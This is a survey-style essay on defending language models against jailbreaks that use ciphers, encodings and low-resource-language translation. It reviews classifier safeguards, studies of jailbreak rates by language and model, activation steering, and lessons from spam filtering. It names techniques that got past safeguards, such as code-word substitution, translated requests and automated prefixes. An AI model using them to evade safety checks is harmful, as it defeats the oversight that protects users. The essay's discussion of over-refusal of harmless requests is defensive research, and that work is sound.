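Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, point out that training a model to refuse adds little computation to each request, but developers have to repeat the expensive training for every new model. Most safeguards outside the model need extra computation for each request. Yuan and colleagues recommend safety training on encoded text, which addresses mismatched generalisation directly, but the training still has to carry over to encodings that the developers did not include.

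The simplest safeguard outside the model decodes the request and passes the plain text to an ordinary filter. Base64, Morse code and code numbers follow fixed rules, so a small program can reverse them with very little computation. Leetspeak and homoglyphs need the kind of rewriting described earlier for toxicity classifiers.

The program first has to detect that something is encoded. Ordinary words can be mistaken for encoded text. The word "fool", for example, is valid Base64 and decodes to three bytes that are not readable text. A sensible rule is to keep a decoded version only if it contains recognisable words, and to give it to the filter along with the original. Writers can also encode a text several times. With ten decoders and up to three layers, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sequences to try, although the program can abandon most of them early.

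A fixed decoder cannot decode a cipher that the writer has invented and explained in the request, but a language model might be able to by following the explanation. In its tests, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a model in this way to rewrite encoded answers in plain English before another model graded them. The paper did not test this model as a live safeguard, so it does not show how many attacks the model would catch. Such a safeguard would add a model call to each request it handled, and it could fail by refusing to rewrite harmful text, as the translator in the October study did. As with code words, the filter should treat such a refusal as undecided.

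### Checking the answer

A classifier can check the model's answer as well as the request, since an answer in plain English needs no decoding. Sharma and colleagues built a system at Anthropic with one classifier for requests and another for answers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and a language model used it to produce examples of harmful and harmless conversations. The researchers paraphrased, translated and otherwise disguised these examples to make training data. The answer classifier updates its score with every token and stops the answer when the score gets too high.

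The researchers tested the system on disguised requests about chemical weapons, including some in cipher. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000.

Some coded answers, however, look innocent on their own, such as "teapot" used to mean "idiot". Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers told the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words.

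Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. They paid testers to attack the old and new systems using eight dangerous questions, and counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so the lower count could be luck. The attacks that worked on all eight questions are further evidence for the exchange classifier. Testers found four against the old system, taking an average of 27 hours each, and one against the new system, which took 100 hours.

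### Paying for a capable judge

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the old pair. A capable judge can also be slow. In the October comparison, GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.6 seconds to judge a request, while Jev took 0.7. A developer can reduce both computation and delay by having a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to the heavier classifier.

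Cunningham and colleagues built two systems like this. In the first, a small language model screened the traffic and passed on about 10% of it. In the second, a linear probe screened the traffic and passed on about 5.5%. A linear probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from the guarded model's internal values. The model already computes those values to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

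| System | Computation, compared with the old pair | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

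If the old pair added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 tests, the last system would add less than 1%. A refusal rate of 0.050% is one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower.

The table does not show that the later systems are secure. Experts working outside the paid programme found attacks on the third system that worked on every question, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. Screening also adds a weakness, because a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

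The choice of classifier is especially important for ciphers. The exchange classifier in the last system is based on Haiku 4.5, which could not decode some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. Wei and colleagues warned about this gap in 2023, and it may help explain how complex ciphers got past Anthropic's classifier in the May study. The gap matters less than it might seem, because a classifier can learn that a strange-looking request is suspicious without decoding it, and because the probe uses the internal values of the guarded model, which has to understand the cipher to answer.

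### Refusing what the filter cannot read

The last option is to refuse any request the safeguard cannot read, which requires no decoding. This would stop even a cipher that nobody has seen before, provided that the safeguard detects that the text is encoded.

Refusing all encoded text would also affect people with harmless reasons to use it. Programmers paste Base64 into questions about faulty code, and students ask for help with cipher exercises. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 5,000 of them contain encoded text, and 50 of those 5,000 are harmful. Refusing all 5,000 would block the 50 harmful requests along with 4,950 harmless ones. The service would be refusing 0.5% of all traffic, ten times as much as Anthropic's latest system in the table.

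Sharma and colleagues chose a narrower rule, training their request classifier to block both attempts to set up coded communication and requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the question. A rule like this would block a request to carry on the conversation in a private code. A programmer could still ask what a Base64 string says, because the answer would be in plain English and the answer classifier could check it.

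The early version of Sharma and colleagues' system put safety far ahead of usefulness. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, attackers found no method that worked on all ten test questions, but the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues attribute the refusals to strict design and thresholds in general, and do not say how many came from blocking coded text. They later reduced the refusals, partly by adding many more examples of harmless requests to the training data.

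How strict a filter should be depends on what the service is for. A shop's customer-service assistant could refuse all encoded text and few customers would notice. A programming assistant has to accept it, so its developer needs to use a program to decode what it can and send the rest to a judge that can understand it as well as the assistant can.

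## Guarding a language model in low-resource languages

Translating a harmful request into a low-resource language can get it past a safeguard much as a cipher does, but most people who write in a language such as Hausa aren't disguising anything. If a chatbot refuses a request in Base64, the user can usually resend it in plain text, but someone who writes in Hausa is already using plain text. Suppose a service receives 20,000 requests a day in Hausa, 20 of them harmful, and its safeguard classifier can't read Hausa. Refusing them all would stop the 20 harmful requests but also block 19,980 harmless ones.

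Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training models. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) puts the number of speakers at about 1.2 billion. Researchers define the category differently. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes any language that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. By that rule Bengali is low-resource, but Yong and colleagues class it as medium-resource.

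### How translation got past GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back. They then sorted the replies by hand. In English, GPT-4 answered just under 1% of the instructions. It did much worse in the four low-resource languages:

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
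| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is higher than any row in the table because Yong and colleagues counted an instruction as successful if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four languages. The average for a single language was only 35%, but different languages succeeded with different instructions. If the four results had been independent, all four would have failed on 0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840 = 16% of the instructions, giving a combined success rate of 84%. The actual rate was a little lower because some instructions tended to fail in several languages.

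Counting this way makes sense for an attacker who can try one language after another, but a fair comparison has to allow the same number of tries. Four high-resource languages combined reached 11%, and four medium-resource languages combined reached 22%. None of those eight exceeded 15% alone. The English figure comes from one try per instruction, so comparing it with the 79% exaggerates the effect of translation.

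The unclear replies fit mismatched generalisation, which also explained the cipher jailbreaks. GPT-4 often misread Hmong, but when its reply was clear, it answered the harmful request 86% of the time, so its poor Hmong prevented more harmful answers than its safety training did.

Deng and colleagues built *MultiJail*, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 1% of the prompts in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues point out that someone who asks a question in Bengali may get a dangerous answer without trying to evade safeguards.

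They also reported 79% for GPT-4, but they counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of nine languages, and they added a well-known English jailbreak to each prompt. Without the jailbreak, the figure was 27.3%. For Bengali alone, the two papers' figures are close, at 13.3% and 12.7%, so much of the difference between their headline figures comes from the choice of languages and how success was counted.

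### The same test on newer models

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the *MultiJail* test on 13 newer models in ten languages, collecting 81,900 responses. For each model, they subtracted the rate of unsafe responses in high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) from the rate in low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). A positive gap means the model was less safe in the low-resource languages.

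| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | −0.3 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

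Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point. Their list supports this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They also date all 13 models to 2025 and 2026, although Gemma 2, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024. Two of the three large gaps therefore belong to small, older models, while the third belongs to Mistral Large 3, a larger, newer model.

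The average unsafe rate across the 13 models was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. A model can have a small gap between these rates and still be unsafe. For example, a model that answered a fifth of harmful requests in every language would have a gap of zero.

Some models are now less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran *MultiJail* on commercial models at different randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations and 1.9 million responses. English had the highest failure rate in 22 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand Bengali does not seem to explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues found signs of it in only 2.2% of Grok's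 replies. GPT models still tended to do worst in Swahili or Javanese.

### Why other studies still find a gap

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) and concluded that the gap persists. They rely partly on the 2023 results above and do not discuss the replication in *ROK-FORTRESS*. A review like this can show that many researchers have found a gap, but not that current models have one.

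Three experiments from 2026 are harder to set aside:

- Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, all languages of West Africa.
- Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.
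- Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

The age and size of the models explain part of the disagreement. Ivanova and Aziz and colleagues used open models from 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 3.1-8B, also had the largest gap in the replication.

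The choice of language also matters. Gemma-2-9B's gap was only 0.7 points in the replication, but Aziz and colleagues found that its refusal rate fell from 94.5% in high-resource languages to 70.3% in low-resource ones. Gemma refused 86% of prompts in Swahili, the only low-resource language in both studies, but 55% in Burmese. The studies also used different prompts, but a test limited to Bengali, Swahili and Javanese could easily miss such a weakness.

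Of the three experiments, only Faruna's tested a leading company's commercial model, and it used just 14 requests per language. The margin of error on the Igala figure is about 25 points. The drop from 90% to 35% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rank the four African languages. The test should be repeated with more requests and newer models.

Translating a prompt can make a model's replies less harmful, depending on the kind of attack. In its main study, *ROK-FORTRESS* tested 14 models with 1,235 elaborate jailbreaks and scored each reply from 0 to 100 using a severity-weighted checklist of harmful content. Translating the prompts into Korean lowered the average score by about 10 points. Changing their setting from American to Korean institutions and places lowered it by about 4 points.

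Lee and colleagues then removed the jailbreaks, leaving short, direct requests. The five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, but the five open models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often. The jailbreaks had been refined through repeated attempts on American models in English, and they probably lost some of their effect in translation. That loss had hidden the open models' weakness in Korean.

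*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compared single harmful requests with conversations that led up to one, in four African languages and on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single requests succeeded more than 10% of the time only on DeepSeek, where the rate reached 17.4% in Zulu. The conversations succeeded far more often, but they also worked in English (53% to 84% of the time, depending on the model), so translation was not the main reason for their success.

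They contrast their low figures for single requests with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili in 2023. That rate must come from Deng and colleagues' test of translation with an added jailbreak. For translation alone, Deng and colleagues reported an average of 14.92% for the same model in three low-resource languages, with Bengali at 28.25%, which leaves at most 16.5% for Swahili. Models have therefore improved less than the contrast suggests.

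Marx and Dunaiski also found that native speakers who rewrote the machine translations and adapted to the model's replies succeeded more often than an automatic script. They conclude that translation quality decides whether these attacks work, but much of the improvement probably came from a person responding to the model. In Afrikaans, for example, success rose from 69% to 89%, but it also rose from 73% to 88% in English, where there was nothing to translate.

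The scoring rule can greatly change the results when models misunderstand the request. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, which would include confused replies. Under that rule, Yong and colleagues' figure for Hmong would have been 95% instead of 29%. The 92% for Tajik is therefore good evidence that the model rarely refuses, but not that it gives useful help that often.

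The prompts themselves add errors. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 translated prompts in *MultiJail*, and they found 40 that were poor or unintelligible. One had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A language model that rated the English originals also judged 45 of the 315 to be harmless or mostly harmless. To separate such problems from real differences between models, Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of a safe reply as

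P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the language adds γ to every prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The last term, α, is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2, and the other terms are zero in English, so that the chance of a safe reply is 88%. If Swahili raises the difficulty of every prompt by 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If one badly translated prompt also has a τ of 1.5, the chance for that prompt falls to 50%. An average over all the prompts would mix the effect of the language with the effect of the bad translation. In the real data, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations were unusually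 common among the most extreme values.

These studies suggest that the gap is small or absent in most leading commercial models when someone sends a plain request in a low-resource language with tens of millions of speakers. It is still large in many small open models. There is little evidence on how commercial models handle languages with far less text, such as Igala, but it suggests a serious gap.

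### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues looked for the difference in the model's internal values, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They averaged these values over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N) in ten high-resource languages. The difference gives a direction,

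v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

and a new prompt with internal values h gets the harmfulness score s = h · v. A higher score means that the prompt looks more like the harmful ones.

The direction predicts harm and also affects refusals. Removing it from the models' internal values cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

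They then scored prompts in the other languages with the same direction. In most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But the scores were lower overall. Suppose harmful prompts in English score about 7, harmless ones score about 2, and the model tends to refuse above 5. If harmful prompts in Khmer score about 4 and harmless ones about 1, the model can still tell them apart, but it refuses neither.

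This suggests that moving the threshold for each language could be an easy repair. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal values and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the program adds the direction to the model's internal values, which encourages a refusal. Otherwise it removes the direction. Across six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. The model needs no retraining and runs at most 2.2% slower, but the method requires access to the model's internal values.

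Even with the repair, the models fail to refuse a third of the harmful requests. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabeled nearly all of these as harmless. In Qwen, it had usually labeled them correctly, but the model answered even after the program added the direction.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment can support. The researchers write that the results rule out a complete absence of information about harm in these models and languages, but the information can still be weak. Ivanova found that harmful and harmless prompts formed poorly separated groups in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of requests the model failed to refuse from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

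The two findings can both be right, because two groups of prompts can overlap in most respects and still rank in roughly the right order along one direction. A developer can check a new language with a few dozen labelled prompts. If the scores separate the two groups well, moving the threshold may be enough; otherwise, the model probably needs more training in that language.

### Choosing a safeguard for many languages

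A developer who can't change the model can translate each request into English and give it to an English classifier. In a 2025 study of toxicity detection, Lemofouet and colleagues report that this beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. This method needs no new training data, but translation errors can hide harmful requests. For example, the classifier is unlikely to flag a request mistranslated as "warm a car". If the translator is a language model, it may also refuse to translate harmful text, as happened in the Chinese test of safety judges. Checking the guarded model's answers requires translating them too.

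Training on data in many languages avoids the translation step. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate safety examples in several languages and trained it on them. This reduced its average rate of unsafe responses outside English from 10.2% to about 4%, though it also made the model somewhat less useful. But translated or generated examples mostly cover harms that an English speaker would think of. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe, a danger that a test translated from English would be unlikely to include.

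Local data can cover such cases. *CultureGuard*, one of the systems in the review, was trained on 386,000 examples adapted to the cultures of nine language groups. In languages other than English, it did better than models trained on plain translations. *LionGuard 2*, a classifier for Singapore, got worse when carelessly translated examples were added to its training data. Collecting good local data takes money and native speakers, and the work has to be repeated for each language.

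A third approach is to train a detector to ignore which language a prompt is in. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, translated English prompts into other languages, translated them back to check that the meaning had not changed, and kept 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks in 11 languages. They trained the detector to represent jailbreaks with similar aims similarly in every language, and differently from harmless prompts. The detector reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and 97.1% in languages it had not been trained on.

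That small drop is encouraging for languages with no safety data. The detector also works separately from the model it protects, so a developer can put it in front of any chatbot. But the collection is small and consists of English prompts and their translations. It doesn't test how well the detector would handle a request originally written in Hausa, or a harmful question with no jailbreak.

For a language with few users and no labelled data, it makes sense to start with translation and add a language-independent detector as a second check. Collecting local data is worth the expense when a service has many users, or when people ask about health or other subjects where a wrong answer could hurt them.

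Whichever safeguard the developer chooses, its false alarms will block harmless requests from people who speak the language. Lee and colleagues found that some models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. The differences between low-resource languages can be larger. Aziz and colleagues found that, before any repair, Gemma refused 1% of harmless requests in Swahili and 30% in Yoruba. Their repair lowered the Yoruba figure to 26% but raised Qwen's refusals of harmless requests in Sinhala from 12% to 26%.

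A safeguard that treats mixing languages as a sign of evasion will flag ordinary conversation. Researchers have used mixed-language prompts as jailbreaks, but Lemofouet and colleagues point out that switching between languages is a normal way to talk in much of Africa.

The overall false positive rate can hide a high rate in one language. If 1% of a service's harmless requests are in Yoruba and the service refuses 30% of them, those refusals add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. The developer has to measure the rate separately for each language, using harmless requests that its speakers wrote.

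## Checking what the older contest predicted about jailbreaks

Spammers and email filters had been adapting to each other for about twenty years before researchers tried ciphers and translated requests on GPT-4 in 2023. The literature on spam is so large that anyone who searches it now, knowing how jailbreaks turned out, will find warnings about them. A fairer test is to count as predictions only what people wrote before 2023. That excludes mismatched generalisation and safety-capability parity, which date from 2023, and the formula that weighs readers' understanding against detection, which dates from 2026.

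Work on spam from 2002 to 2011 suggests five expectations about jailbreaks to test. The researchers were not thinking about chatbots, but choosing the five with hindsight still makes their work look slightly more predictive than it was.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. It learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then gives a message the score

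log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)),

where the sum covers the words in the message. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds 2.3 to the score. A word four times as common in legitimate mail subtracts 1.4. The filter blocks any message that scores above a threshold.

The spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added or replaced. The filter gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for missing a spam, and loses at least 10 for blocking a legitimate message. Suppose a spam scores 5 above the threshold, and the spammer knows some innocent words that each lower the score by 1.4. Adding four of them gets the message through, for a net gain of 20 − 4 = 16 points. If the message needed more than 20 words, the spammer would lose points overall.

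Dalvi and colleagues then built an adjusted filter that calculates which disguised messages a sensible spammer would send. In this example, the possible results are:

| | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spam | Blocked: spammer 0, filter +1 | Passes: spammer +20, filter −1 |
| Spam with four added words | Passes: spammer +16, filter −1 | Blocked: spammer −4, filter +1 |

The adjusted filter lets plain spam through because it was designed on the assumption that a spammer would have added the four words, so it treats a message that looks like spam but lacks them as innocent. In every cell of the table, one side would do better by switching, so the two sides keep switching in a cycle.

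In their experiment, the ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages in their original wording and all 481 after the simulated spammer added innocent words. The adjusted filter missed 93 of the padded messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adjusted filter missed 164.

The researchers also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, and the contest never settled. After the spammer used certain innocent words heavily, the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer dropped them, the filter came to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

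Their adjusted filter had an advantage because the spammer did not know it had changed, although the spammer did know exactly how the original filter scored each word. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called these assumptions unrealistic and studied what a spammer could do with less information. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, a method that sets the weights of all the words together. The second missed 31% less spam than the first under normal conditions.

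They then counted how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public collections of text with spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| Testing words on the filter | 59 words, after 3,083 test emails | 20 words, after 4,262 |
| Testing to find the best words | 29 words, after 61,982 test emails | 9 words, after 68,987 |

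The filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail was also easier for a spammer to defeat by testing messages against it, because it gave a few words very large weights. Adding random dictionary words did not help the spammer. It made a message look more suspicious, because so much spam already contained them.

Lowd and Meek found only one remedy, which was frequent retraining. Adding the most effective words to spam cut the amount blocked by 87% for a naive Bayes filter and 99.9% for a maximum entropy filter. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much as before. But the test used the same kind of word list again, so it doesn't show how well the retrained filters would work against a new kind.

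### What contained spam in practice

Retraining worked well for filters that learned from one person's mail. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described such a filter, which missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that misspelling made spam easier to catch. The word "Viagra" indicated a 98.48% probability of spam, while "V1agra" indicated 99.98%.

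This is the opposite of Perspective, whose score for an insult fell when someone added a letter. Graham's filter kept learning from new spam, and hardly anyone except spammers writes "V1agra". In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) considered this a major advantage for developers, since most traces of spammers' tricks never occur in legitimate mail. Social media filters lack that advantage because many people disguise words in harmless posts.

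Email providers also looked at who sent a message. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe how Google's Gmail checked which domain a message came from and recorded how much spam each domain and network address had sent. It immediately labelled mail from the worst sources as spam. Respelling a word doesn't improve a sender's record, so spammers opened thousands of accounts at reputable free email services. These services required new users to solve a puzzle that was difficult for programs, so the spammers got people to solve the puzzles.

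Google has since made its rules stricter. In 2022 it began requiring all mail to Gmail addresses to have some form of authentication, which confirms where a message came from. The number of unauthenticated messages reaching users fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. This figure doesn't measure the fall in spam, because some senders will have added authentication. Since February 2024, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has also had to make it easy to unsubscribe. Gmail began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025, including by rejecting messages, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

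Another approach was to trace the payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected three months of spam and made over 100 purchases from the sites it advertised. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*Secret to Stopping Spam*) that the business will continue if a technical fix barely affects its income. The study identified a weak point in the business but did not show that pressure on the banks reduced spam.

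These measures worked alongside filters that read the text, and none of these accounts separates their effects.

### Patched disguises return in new forms

Graham wrote in 2002 that "spam evolves" and compared most earlier defences to pesticides that breed resistant bugs. Dalvi and colleagues likewise described spammers inventing new tricks whenever filters began to detect the old ones.

Language models have followed the pattern that the older contest predicted. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play jailbreaks but not Base64 ones. When Anthropic later checked answers with a separate classifier, attackers had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. Outside experts also found ways past a later system built to catch these substitutions.

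However, old disguises don't necessarily start working again. By May 2026, most ciphers rarely got past Anthropic's classifier, and the language gap had narrowed to almost nothing in several leading models. In the 2004 simulation, abandoned words became useful again because the filter relearned their meaning from the latest round of mail. A developer can avoid this by keeping old attacks in the training data and in every later test.

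### Evasion depends on what the reader can read and the filter cannot

Wittel and Wu came close to stating this in 2004. They observed that most spammers attacked the way a filter broke a message into words, rather than the filter's statistics. For example, spammers added spaces or used layout codes that the recipient never saw.

The cipher jailbreaks of 2023 exploited the same kind of gap, since models could read some encodings in which their training had not led them to refuse harmful requests. The gap can persist when the safeguard is a weaker model than the one it protects, as with Anthropic's classifier based on Haiku 4.5.

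The expectation held for disguised requests, but it does not explain jailbreaks in general. Pretending that plain English was a cipher worked on GPT-4. Conversations in ordinary English that led up to a harmful request worked on later models. A developer whose safeguard can read everything the model can would therefore still have to deal with these attacks.

### Evasion costs the reader understanding

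Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer would not alter an email so much that it no longer helped sell the product. Spam already drew responses from, at best, 15 recipients in a million, and Graham expected filters to make it even less effective by forcing spammers to tone down their sales pitches.

Some ciphers greatly reduced language models' performance in 2023, but the loss has shrunk as models have improved. It also depends on the task. Across the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the average relative loss of accuracy was 21.8% on difficult science questions that required reasoning and 12.0% on biology questions that mainly required recall.

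Their strongest attack hardly fits the expectation. It used an automated search to find text to put in front of the unchanged question. Between 92% and 100% of harmful requests with this added text got past the classifier, while the strongest model lost only 2% of its accuracy on harmless questions. Versions that were better at fooling the classifier did not reduce accuracy further.

This resembles Lowd and Meek's attack more than it does a cipher. In both cases, the attacker adds text that the reader can ignore, and finds that text by repeatedly testing the filter. The expectation held for altered text, though the penalty for altering it is shrinking. But work on spam had already shown in 2005 that attackers can avoid that penalty by adding text instead.

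### Once spelling is repaired, evaders turn to meaning

In 2003, Graham thought that hiding suspicious words had failed completely and that only rewriting a message in more neutral language was likely to work. He had predicted in 2002 that spam would shrink to a bland sentence and a link, and a year later most of the 0.3% of spam that got past his filter looked like that.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Attackers did start using innocent names for chemicals, and Fillies and colleagues found that code words got past models that easily recognised respellings. But those researchers chose the disguises themselves, so their experiment shows which disguises can work but not which ones attackers use. Ciphers also remained common in Zhu and colleagues' collection, which came mostly from people who had attacked real safeguards.

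The expectation was therefore only partly correct. A spammer whose misspellings no longer worked could not switch to Morse code, because customers would not decode it. Someone attacking a language model can switch to a harder cipher as well as to subtler wording.

Graham also expected rewriting to be too much work for most spammers, since software could misspell words automatically but it "would take AI" to rephrase a message. Lowd and Meek suggested that a language model could turn a list of innocent words into plausible sentences. Both tasks are now easy to automate, so the labour involved no longer discourages this kind of evasion.

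### Signals outside the text matter more over time

This expectation relies most on hindsight. The history of spam supports it, but Graham argued the opposite in 2002. He thought spammers could get around every other barrier but always had to deliver their message, so a filter that recognised the message would beat them.

The expectation is largely untested for language models. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) recommend controlling who has access to a model and monitoring what users do. None of the jailbreak studies described earlier measured how much an account's history helps catch disguised requests.

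Such signals may be less useful against jailbreaks than they were against spam. A spammer has to send millions of messages, but somebody seeking dangerous instructions may need only one answer and can ask for it from a new account. There is also no sale for a bank to block. But finding a jailbreak usually takes many attempts. Paid testers of Anthropic's older system found one serious weakness for every 53,000 attempts. A service could notice that much testing from an account even if it could not read the individual requests.

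### What the older contest did not prepare people for

A spammer cannot expect a stranger to learn a code before reading an advertisement, but a language model will try to follow a code that the user explains in the same message, and can then answer in it. This changes what the filter has to catch, because the harmful part of spam is in the incoming message, while the harmful part of a jailbroken conversation is usually in the reply. The ability to learn codes had limits in 2023, when GPT-4 could not learn a randomly shuffled alphabet.

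A model's reading ability also improves with each new version. People pick up new slang, but they don't get noticeably better at decoding ciphers from year to year, so an email filter that could read everything its users could read would have stayed adequate for a long time. But a language model's safeguard can fall behind even when the attacks stay the same, if the developer upgrades the model and not the safeguard.

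The same progress helps the defender. The program that decoded disguised spam in 2005 was too slow for company mail filters, and an email provider could not ask recipients to read each message before deciding whether to deliver it. An AI developer can ask the model it is guarding, or another as capable, what a request means. Unlike an email provider, whose readers were its customers, the developer can also retrain the model to refuse harmful requests or use the model's internal activations to detect them.

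### Why a filter that judges meaning cannot be complete

Glukhov and colleagues make the strongest argument that improving a filter's ability to interpret text will never be enough. They consider a filter that is given only the model's answers and blocks those with a forbidden meaning. To illustrate, suppose the model can give only two answers, "you idiot", which the filter blocks, and "you teapot", which it allows.

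1. A harmful text is still harmful in code if the recipient can decode it, so the filter should block the coded version too.
2. The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
3. For every permitted answer, there is some code that turns a forbidden answer into it. In this case, the code swaps "idiot" and "teapot".
4. The filter does not know which code the user has in mind. When it sees "you teapot", it cannot rule out the swap, so it has to block that answer as well.
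5. The same reasoning applies to any permitted answer in a larger set. The filter must therefore either block everything or permit everything.

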